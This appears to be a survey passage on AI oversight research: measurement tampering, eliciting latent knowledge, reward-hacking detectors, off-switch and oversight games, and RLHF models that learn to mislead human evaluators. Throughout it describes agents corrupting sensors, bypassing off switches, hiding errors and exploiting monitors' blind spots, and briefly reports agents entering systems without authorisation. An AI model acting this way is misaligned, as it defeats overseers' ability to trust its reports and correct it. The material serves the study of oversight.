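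The nearest evidence comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained an assistant to help a player build houses in Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player wanted. A standard reinforcement-learning method produced assistants that built at most 7% of the structure. Their method, which predicts the human's actions and plans ahead, built 27% and reduced the number of blocks a simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. Large assistance games can therefore be solved well enough to be useful, but this one doesn't test whether an assistant would interfere with what the human observes, because the player can see all the blocks.

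They train the assistant as the best response to a fixed model of the human, which raises a concern. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is unnecessary when the human can adapt as well, by garbling a richer signal herself or by using messages. A human model that always picks its favourite node can't do this, so training against it could favour misleading displays of nodes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead gives algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal policies together over repeated rounds. In that setting, only the human has private information, so the assistant has nothing to convey by hiding things.

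Real deployments may also involve people outside the game. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an attacker and a defender both receive advice from an AI system. In some of these games, the system must reveal the state selectively to help the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker. An overseer whose assistant withholds information for this reason would be safer from the attacker, but would also see less of what she might want to correct.

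## Measurements that the agent can alter

An assistant that shares the human's payoff interferes with what she observes only when doing so benefits her. An agent that pursues a proxy has no such restraint, and may find it easier to change her instruments' readings than the thing they measure. The New Zealand hospital staff who stopped the clock early changed the reading, and Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable enough AI agent would do the same.

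### A camera and a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imagined vault in which an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would judge to be good. People can follow some sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

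The omitted attribute is whether the diamond is there. People can easily name it, but they get the same signal from a corrupted camera as from a working camera pointed at a safe diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider installing more cameras that watch one another. They think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a sophisticated enough system. They also don't want people to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

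*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes questioning the predictor instead of relying on the camera. To predict what a corrupted camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent the corruption. The paper therefore suggests training an extra component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The general problem is also called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means that the model uses the knowledge without expressing it.

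People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI system ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. Two different reporters fit all of these answers. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so it answers "no" when the diamond is gone. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers "yes" whenever the tampering fools her, and an overseer who relied on it would learn nothing beyond what she already believed. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

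Researchers have extracted hidden knowledge in easier settings. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its internal activity. They could check the answer because they had chosen the word themselves.

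### Rewards from a faulty sensor

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that an agent cannot answer such questions from readings alone. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines what the robot observes there. Random noise would average out over many readings, but the shower gives the same wrong reading every time.

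Their first theorem allows any corruption function. The worst-case loss of any policy, measured against the best policy, is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that all the readings stay the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds.

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 while cleaning. If the sensor is right, the shower is worth 1 and cleaning is worth 0. In the mirror world, the readings are the same but the values are swapped. As with the feeds that look alike, no policy is right in both worlds, so the robot loses at least 0.5 per step in one of them, while the worst policy loses 1. An overseer who judges the robot by its sensor cannot tell the two worlds apart either.

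Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. The robot knows that at most q states corrupt their readings, that it can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, if q is at least 2, two kinds of Bayesian robot can lose almost all the available reward. The first maximises observed reward and ends up in the shower. The second treats readings only as evidence about true reward and settles on the state whose reading seems most promising. But the same readings are possible in a world where that state has the lowest true reward. With ten states open to corruption, either robot can lose an average of 0.9 reward per step in the long run.

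The robot has this problem partly because it can learn about the shower only by standing in it. It would help if the robot could also learn about one state while in another, for example from a supervisor's choices or an occasional careful human evaluation. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings the robot takes there. In both rooms, the robot reads that the first room is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be right, because if either were wrong, both rooms would be corrupt. If the robot could read only the value of the room it was in, the same values would rule out only one possibility, that the first room is worth 1 and the second 0.

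Theorem 19 generalises this. The robot can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can read that state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case it takes the majority reading, which is correct because at most q readings are wrong and the right ones all agree. If two states may be corrupt, five readings are enough. With four, two wrong readings could match and tie with the two right ones.

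Cross-checking suits sensors whose faults depend on where the robot is, not on what it is looking at. Everitt and colleagues think other errors, such as a supervisor's misjudgements, probably need different assumptions. Cross-checking also fails without some limit on the corruption, because a world with no corrupt states looks the same as one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

### Four datasets from 2023

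*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four datasets for testing whether detectors can find measurement tampering in practice. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements so that they indicate a success that has not happened. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome, which the detectors don't see in training.

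| Dataset | Hidden fact | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a simulated diamond is still in its vault after a short program runs | Three checks of the vault's contents | Programs made only of simple actions |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story reaches its profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses transactions | Simple stories |
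| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers three changes to it | Whether the edited text has three matching properties | No other change imitates the three |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer |

On the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth, as they would for actions simple enough for people to understand. The untrusted examples include both real positives and fake positives, in which every measurement indicates success but there is none. The detector has no labels showing which positives are real. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

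The detectors start from a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. Most then add a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The four main methods are:

- Probing for evidence of tampering: the probe learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.
- Dirtiness probing: the probe learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that the fakes look stranger than the real ones.
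- Probing after concept erasure: the researchers remove the information about whether all measurements are positive from the model's internal activity, then train a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning: they retrain the model without telling it that untrusted examples with all-positive measurements count as successes.

The first method depends on failed tampering attempts. If an agent corrupts only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict, and the probe can learn what an attempt looks like inside the model. The hope is that successful attempts look similar there.

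On the diamond dataset, the first method scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these results nearly match a probe trained on the truth, and in another that they are nowhere near it. On the stories, the first method did best but was far from perfect, and some simple baselines ranked fakes above real successes. The first method also beat the baselines on text properties, but no method beat them on function correctness.

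It is unclear whether the methods or the datasets caused the failures. In the last two datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. For example, a program that passes some tests and fails others may contain an honest mistake rather than a failed attempt at tampering.

An overseer also has to choose a score below which to reject examples. For the two best probes on the diamond data, the researchers estimated this cut-off without using the true labels, by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real successes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. These results come from fixed data, with no agent learning to evade the probes.

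### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Few later researchers seem to have used these datasets. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that learns several concepts, all of which fit the trusted data. In the vault, this would mean keeping both the direct translator and the human simulator as candidates.

Most recent work instead tests whether detectors can find reward hacking in transcripts of language models at work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models, with no extra training, on 5,021 responses from six public sources, and the best model scored 0.962. This score isn't comparable with the 0.93 from 2023, because the detectors had to separate hacks from all kinds of clean responses, not only from genuine successes. Roger and colleagues chose not to just ask a model, although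 they thought that would solve at least some of their datasets. In the cases that worry them, the model understands more than people do, and its answer may reflect what people would think instead of what it knows.

The high average also includes weaker results. For the four strongest models with complete results, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 points lower on the two sources with long transcripts of agents using tools, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. These sources differ from the others in several ways, so Quan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to tool use alone. When the hack interfered with the testing environment, the four models were right only 54–72% of the time, though there were at most 43 such examples.

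Other results vary with how much information the detector has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), monitors with a fixed procedure missed reward hacking in three of six training runs, and access to the proxy score did not make them more accurate on the other three. A detector that learned from labelled examples of cheating in code scored 0.997 in *hacktrace* (2026), and stayed accurate when its developers used it to penalise cheating during training. Scores are much lower for sabotage hidden in research code, where the best AI auditor in Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reached 0.77.

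### Cases where the truth is known

Calculating any of these scores requires some cases in which the truth is known. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lacked public data on real incidents against which to measure its monitors, so it assembled the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models. For programming tasks, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three instruments with one another and with human review. A language-model judge worked well in unambiguous cases, and extra tests that the agent had not seen added little. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds exploits into the tasks so that a program can check with certainty whether an agent used one, but this works only for exploits that the designers thought of.

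Known cases also have to resemble the unknown ones in the right respect. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes detectors that its researchers trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones. In the original version of the task, a detector could reach perfect accuracy just by checking which of two names appeared in the prompt. A real agent's tampering is unlikely to be marked this way.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using trusted cases to detect tampering without any examples of it. Researchers would use these cases to learn why the model normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, then test whether the same reason explains a new prediction. If the diamond appears on camera for some other reason, the prediction is suspect even if nobody can say what happened. To apply this test, the overseer needs access to the model's internal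 workings and a way to tell one reason from another.

### Instruments that fail together

Instead of known cases, the overseer can use several instruments that fail independently. Suppose the content feed is at (5, 5, 7, 1), and she adds well-being (D) to the proxy, measured by the lowest result of several surveys, which she wants to reach 5. Raising D from 1 to 5 takes 24 units of the shared resource, while making one survey show 5 takes 10. With one or two surveys, altering them takes fewer units than improving well-being. With three, altering them takes 30, so the agent does better to improve well-being. But if all the surveys store their results in one database, and a single action there changes them all for 10 units, adding more surveys doesn't help. An efficient agent is no safer, because altering the database disturbs the other attributes less than improving well-being does.

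The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that developers may unintentionally build powerful systems that corrupt sensors if sensors are easier to corrupt than goals are to achieve. In Theorem 19, an action that reaches every instrument makes q as large as the number of instruments, so no majority can be trusted. Such an action also removes the disagreements between instruments that the best probe learned from in 2023. Training makes these disagreements rarer still because it rewards an agent for leaving none. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or that developers could train a copy of the agent to attempt it in a safe environment.

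Detectors face the same problem when developers use them in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares realistic monitors with simulated ones that make errors at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate. An agent can learn to exploit a realistic monitor's blind spots because they follow a pattern, which random errors do not.

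Arms-control inspectors also worry about tampering with radiation detectors. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes a check in which they run one detector at many randomly chosen settings and use the results as a signature to reveal tampering with another detector of the same type. The second detector's results may also differ because of manufacturing or wear, so the inspectors have to distinguish these harmless differences from signs of tampering.

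Even a perfect tampering detector would help only with outcomes that people can measure soon enough to act on. Roger and colleagues expect it to be useful for overseeing an AI that runs a power plant, where most failures are concrete and show up quickly. It would help less with research whose value people can recognise only once the whole problem is solved. They also expect that overseers would usually need measurements within about a week of an action. By that standard, the hospital's 28-day readmission rate is available too late, and a decline in the feed's community well-being could take a year to show.

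## Switching an agent off without knowing what it knows

An overseer who can't trust her instruments may want to stop the agent while she investigates. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revision model, she can send OFF whenever she looks, and the agent obeys. But an agent that can act in the world may also be able to disable its off switch. Almost any goal gives it a reason to do so, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

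### An agent unsure of what the human wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when an agent would not disable its off switch. A robot can take one action, which is worth U to a human. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot also wants to maximize U, but only she knows what U is.

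Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 6 and a 30% chance that it is worth −4. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, because the human stops the robot whenever the action would do harm. The difference of 1.2 is the average harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It gains because her decision gives it evidence about U.

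The gain from waiting depends on how well she chooses. If her mistakes follow the choice rule that Lang and colleagues use for comparisons, waiting is worth 3.86 with β = 0.5 but only 2.23 with β = 0.1, and in the second case the robot does better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from her, and waiting is as good as acting only if she never errs.

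The human must also know U, so she has to see every attribute the action would affect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the robot may lack a crucial fact that the human has. Their model doesn't cover the reverse case, in which the human lacks a crucial fact that the robot has.

### The file deletion game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three moves and the shared payoff but lets each player see only part of the state. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. Not running it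 is worth 0.

| Human sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0.

Suppose the assistant always asks for approval. On version 1.0, the human weighs +3 against −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she weighs −1 against +5, so she approves. The code runs in two of the four states, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

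The assistant could instead run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The human answers as before, but the code now also runs in the state worth +3, which raises the average to 7/4.

| Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant, without ever asking | 0.50 |
| The human, every time | 1.00 |
| The assistant for legacy code, the human for modern code | 1.75 |
| Someone who sees both the version and the code | 2.00 |

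The pair of policies worth 1.75 is better than any other. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses its off switch, even though it has the same payoff as the human and she is perfectly rational. Her caution on version 1.0 is reasonable given what she can see, but it is unnecessary when the code is legacy code, which can't crash her computer.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

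The conflict disappears if one player's observations include all the information the other's provide about the state. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations redundant if they add no information about the state to the human's, which makes them a garbling of hers. In that case, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. If the human's observations are redundant instead, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. In both cases, the better-informed player can decide alone, even if neither player sees the whole state.

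To see why, suppose the assistant's signal is redundant, and replace it with an exact copy of the human's. She now knows everything the assistant knows, so she can make any decision it would have made, and it loses nothing by always waiting. The payoff from always waiting depends only on what she sees, so it stays the same when the assistant gets its poorer signal back. The poorer signal can't raise the highest possible payoff, so always waiting is still optimal.

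In the file deletion game, a human who could also see the type of code would earn the full payoff of 2 if the assistant always asked. An assistant that could also see the version would earn 2 without asking. Free and complete communication has the same effect. The assistant can always defer if it can report everything it sees to the human, and it never needs to defer if the human can report everything to it.

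The result gives the assistant less authority than it may seem to, because Garber and colleagues treat the human's preferences as part of what she observes. Even an assistant that sees the world better than she does doesn't know everything she knows unless it also knows what she wants.

### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues give counterexamples showing that informing the human, or keeping the assistant ignorant, does not always make the assistant defer more, although these two extremes suggest that it should. In a variant of the file deletion game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, here called P and Q.

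| Version | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where the average payoff is −0.75, and approves on 2.0. If the assistant ran code P without asking, the code would also run in the states worth +1 and −2, for a net loss. The assistant therefore always asks, and the average payoff is 1.

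If she can see the full number, she still refuses on 1.0 but approves on 1.1, where the average is +0.5. When the code is P, approving on 1.1 is a mistake that loses 2, and asking no longer prevents it. The assistant then does better to run code P without asking, because that also gains the +1 on version 1.0. The average payoff is 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it still asked every time. The assistant therefore asks half as often when the human is better informed.

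In the other counterexample, the assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. She knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. All six cases are equally likely.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

When there are many bugs, the assistant should fix them without asking, because novices and experts both benefit. When there are few or some, it should ask, and novices will accept while experts refuse. This gives the best possible average payoff, 1.83. If the assistant can't tell some bugs from many, it has to treat the two cases alike. If it asked in both, experts with many bugs would refuse help worth 2 to them, whereas if it asked in neither, experts with some bugs would lose only 1. It therefore asks only when there are few bugs, which is a third of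 the time instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls to 1.67.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. Suppose the assistant sees X, Y or Z, the human sees a number from 1 to 4, and each number is equally likely. Each entry below is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of what the assistant sees. A policy's average payoff is the sum of the entries for the states in which the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

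| Human sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the assistant can't send messages, it should always ask. The human then approves only when she sees 4, for an average of 7.5. If it has two different messages, it should use them to tell her whether it sees X or Y, and act alone when it sees Z, which raises the average to 9.88. With a third message it can report everything, so it always asks again and the average is 10.25. X and Y can be as rare as one likes, so the second message can take the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. (Garber and colleagues' own table in effect has −1 in place of −0.75. This produces a tie, because an assistant that always asks and uses one message for both X and Z does equally well. The small change breaks the tie.)

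Restricting the human's messages can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, the assistant asks 40% of the time when the human can first send it one of two messages, but 20% of the time when she can't.

### Why the payoff never falls

In all these examples, the players do at least as well with more information as with less. If a player gets a better signal, both can ignore the improvement and play as before, so the best available payoff can't fall. Garber and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which extends Blackwell's comparison of signals to players with a common payoff.

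The same argument doesn't apply to deference, because the players aren't trying to maximise it. Each pair of policies makes the action go ahead in some set of states, and the best pair produces the best set that the players' signals allow. Better information makes new sets available. For the human who sees the full version number, one new set contains every state except the one worth −5, and the players can achieve it only if the assistant runs code P without asking. In the bug-fixing example, the assistant has to ask more often to achieve the new set.

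The guarantee covers only noise that affects each player's signal separately, or that depends on a shared random event. Suppose the human and the assistant each see one of two coin tosses, and acting is worth 2 if the tosses differ and −1 if they match. Their best average is 0.75. If the human instead learns only whether the tosses differ and the assistant sees nothing, the average is 1. The guarantee doesn't cover this change because computing her new signal requires combining what the two players saw separately.

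The guarantee also assumes that the human understands what a request for approval means. In the file deletion game, an assistant that asks only about modern code reveals the type of code by asking. A human who ignores such clues can do worse when she has more information. For example, suppose the state consists of a number from 1 to 3, which the human may see, and a letter, which the assistant sees.

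| Number | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact number, she refuses on 2, where the average is −0.5, and the assistant does best by always asking, which gives an average of 0.33. If she sees only whether the number is 3, she approves both 1 and 2. The assistant then asks on A and switches itself off on B, and the average is 0.50. An assistant that can choose her signal would therefore choose the vaguer one, as some of Emmons and colleagues' assistants do. If she saw the exact number and realised that the assistant asks only on A, she would approve on 2 as well, and the average would also be 0.50.

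The earlier results, however, also hold when the human understands what a request means. In the examples with the version number and the bugs, she gives the same answers whether she understands a request's meaning or ignores it, so the assistant still asks less when she knows more or when it knows less.

### Choosing when to ask

Garber and colleagues assume that asking for approval does not reduce the payoff, and cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original game's main results need this assumption. In the example with the robot, if asking reduced the payoff by more than 1.2, the robot would act at once. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, include such penalties in a game with many steps. At each step, a pretrained agent that nobody can modify proposes an action. A control layer either plays the action or asks, and the human simultaneously decides whether to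 trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she chooses to oversee.

Unlike the players in Garber and colleagues' model, both players in Overman and Bayati's model see the whole state. Their main theorem covers Markov potential games, in which any change a player makes to its own policy changes its expected payoff by exactly as much as it changes a single quantity common to both players. They also assume that, apart from this common quantity, the human gains nothing from more requests. Under these conditions, if the layer gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose. The result is immediate in the simplest case, where both players share the same reward.

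The agent and the human share a reward that subtracts a penalty for unsafe actions and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. If at least one pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce this penalty by changing only their own policy without giving up safety.

Overman and Bayati tested the game on a grid where lava had appeared on the agent's usual routes. The two players learned to avoid the lava completely, and their rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28%. They also trained two language models, one in each role, on 114 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a trading account, and tested them on 30 others. The models learned to ask and oversee more than 99% of the time at risky steps and less than 4% at safe ones. A language model played the human, so the results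 don't show whether people would learn the same habits.

Designers must also specify in advance which actions are unsafe in each state. An action that harms an attribute the specification omits carries no penalty, but asking about the action carries one, so both players learn to let it proceed.

### A robot that knows about the shelf

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, from July 2026, uses a similar interface but gives each side private information. Its main example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the human operator can't see. She knows how much she values speed and safety, but the robot doesn't.

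The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it's unsound, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't reduce it. If she treats a request as routine, she relies on her estimate of 49 and lets the robot proceed. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls even though the robot knew it probably would fall.

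The outcome changes if both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is unsound. An operator who minds the hazard then learns from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds. Whenever the bracket is unsound, asking gains an expected 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, which averages 96 over all brackets. Asking is worthwhile as long as the robot puts the chance that she minds above 100/840, or about 12%, however common unsound brackets are. An operator who ignores the signal, by contrast, oversees only if she already thinks the chance of an unsound bracket is above 34%.

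The failure also depends on the robot having only two moves. In Garber and colleagues' game, it could switch itself off. With these numbers, switching off would be better than going ahead unless the other kind of operator valued the hazardous retrieval at more than 840.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the hazard from accidents, because 90% of retrievals with an unsound bracket end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and none do with a sound one. The robot can also keep asking until she learns what a request means. The paper's exact results for this threshold cover only two kinds of operator and two conditions of the bracket, with independent probabilities. They also exclude effects of one action on later rounds, such as a blocked aisle. The paper contains no experiments.

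### What a shared payoff leaves out

If the assistant maximises exactly what the human values, bypassing the off switch can't be bad for her on average. Garber and colleagues respond that the shared payoff in such a game may represent only what she acts to maximise, so it can be a proxy that omits attributes she cares about.

Suppose that in the file deletion game, legacy code on version 1.0 also deletes a folder of family photos, a loss of 4 that the payoff table doesn't include. With that loss counted, the policy that scored 1.75 is worth (3 − 4 − 1 + 5)/4 = 0.75, while always asking is still worth 1. When the assistant asks, the human saves the photos by accident, because she refuses on version 1.0 for fear of a crash. If she knew that the code would delete the photos, she could refuse for that reason, but only if the assistant asked. The guarantee that more information never lowers the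 payoff doesn't cover this loss, because it applies only to the payoff the players maximise.

Overman and Bayati allow the two players' rewards to differ somewhat. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the control layer lowers the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40, which is four times the reward for reaching the goal in their grid. To apply this limit to an omitted attribute, the overseer would need to know how much a single step could harm that attribute.

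## What human overseers miss in experiments and in deployment

The overseers in the formal models know what they value, never tire, and act on whatever their signals imply. Experiments show how far real people differ from them, as do several incidents in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation and the company found out days or weeks later.

### Approval and correctness

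Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a language model more accurate or only more convincing. Their models are small by today's standards, but the researchers knew the correct answer in every case, so they could check whether the answers people approved were right.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. They trained this model in two ways, one with a reward based on careful human judgements of such arguments and the other with a reward based on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic puzzle. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs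 that passed the puzzle's two simplest tests. Human evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the text and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Using 250 questions for each trained model, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

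| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after training than before, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result.

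Approval also became weaker evidence that a program was correct. Suppose half of all programs are correct and the students approve 70% of the correct ones. The share of approved programs that are wrong then rises from about 30% before training to about 41% after.

To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the same questions. This time correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions about texts, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to argue for them, and readers often said they were unsure.

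Compared with these models, the ones trained on the imperfect rewards roughly fit Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, because people overrate their work more and also like it better. Lang and colleagues' overseer never sees part of the run, whereas these evaluators had the whole text or program but lacked the time or skill to judge it accurately. This supports Emmons's idea that a partial view can also represent limited reasoning. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students stopped trying to read them and ran tests instead. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

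A probe of these models' internal activity did little better than chance at detecting flawed code, although the method had scored 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two narrow tasks, evaluators of similar skill, and yes-or-no verdicts. The result for programs is also weaker evidence that models learn to persuade people, because the reward was a rule that the researchers wrote. The trained model may only have learned to pass simple tests, including those that the students happened to write.

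### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suggest asking for feedback only after the evaluator has seen how a chatbot's advice turns out. Someone who rates the advice at the end of the conversation has to predict its outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Because letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, the researchers use a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens. They show this to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

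Liang and colleagues' main test is a shopping assistant. The user wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant can see the features of three options, but the user can't. The user's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. If it has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by what she paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gives a utility of 0.8. A larger language model played the user and the evaluator and predicted the outcomes. The training data had 10,000 comparisons for each setting.

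With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so the average user would have done better to buy nothing. With feedback after the simulated outcome, both rose, and utility became positive. In one example, the user wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the other said that none did. Training on outcomes also did better with advice on restaurants and courses. Most of these results come from simulated users, but Liang and colleagues report that their method also improved utility and satisfaction in an online study with people.

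The theory behind the method doesn't require an accurate simulator. The person's prediction depends on beliefs that the assistant shaped during the conversation. Developers can keep the simulator's prediction independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of its instructions. The assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

However, the outcome has to reveal what the overseer could not see in the conversation or log. In the NumPy example, an overseer who tries to use NumPy before rating the run learns whether a silent installation succeeded, so she values each choice at its true return. When half of all installations succeed, training then produces the quiet installation, which it never did when she judged by the log alone.

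The same approach fails in the CUDA example if she learns only whether CUDA runs, because CUDA doesn't run after either a decision to stop or a hidden failure. Her suspicion stays the same, so the agent may still learn to hide its errors.

Delay does less harm here than it did to the overseer of the content feed, whose agent kept moving while she waited for her readings, because developers can hold back a rating until they know the outcome. But they can simulate only the outcomes they think of. In the shopping tests, a table listed every feature that mattered. If a real buyer also cared how long a television lasts, and the simulator left out durability, the evaluator would give top marks for recommending a television that met the stated requirement but broke down within a year.

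### Checks that a faulty program also passes

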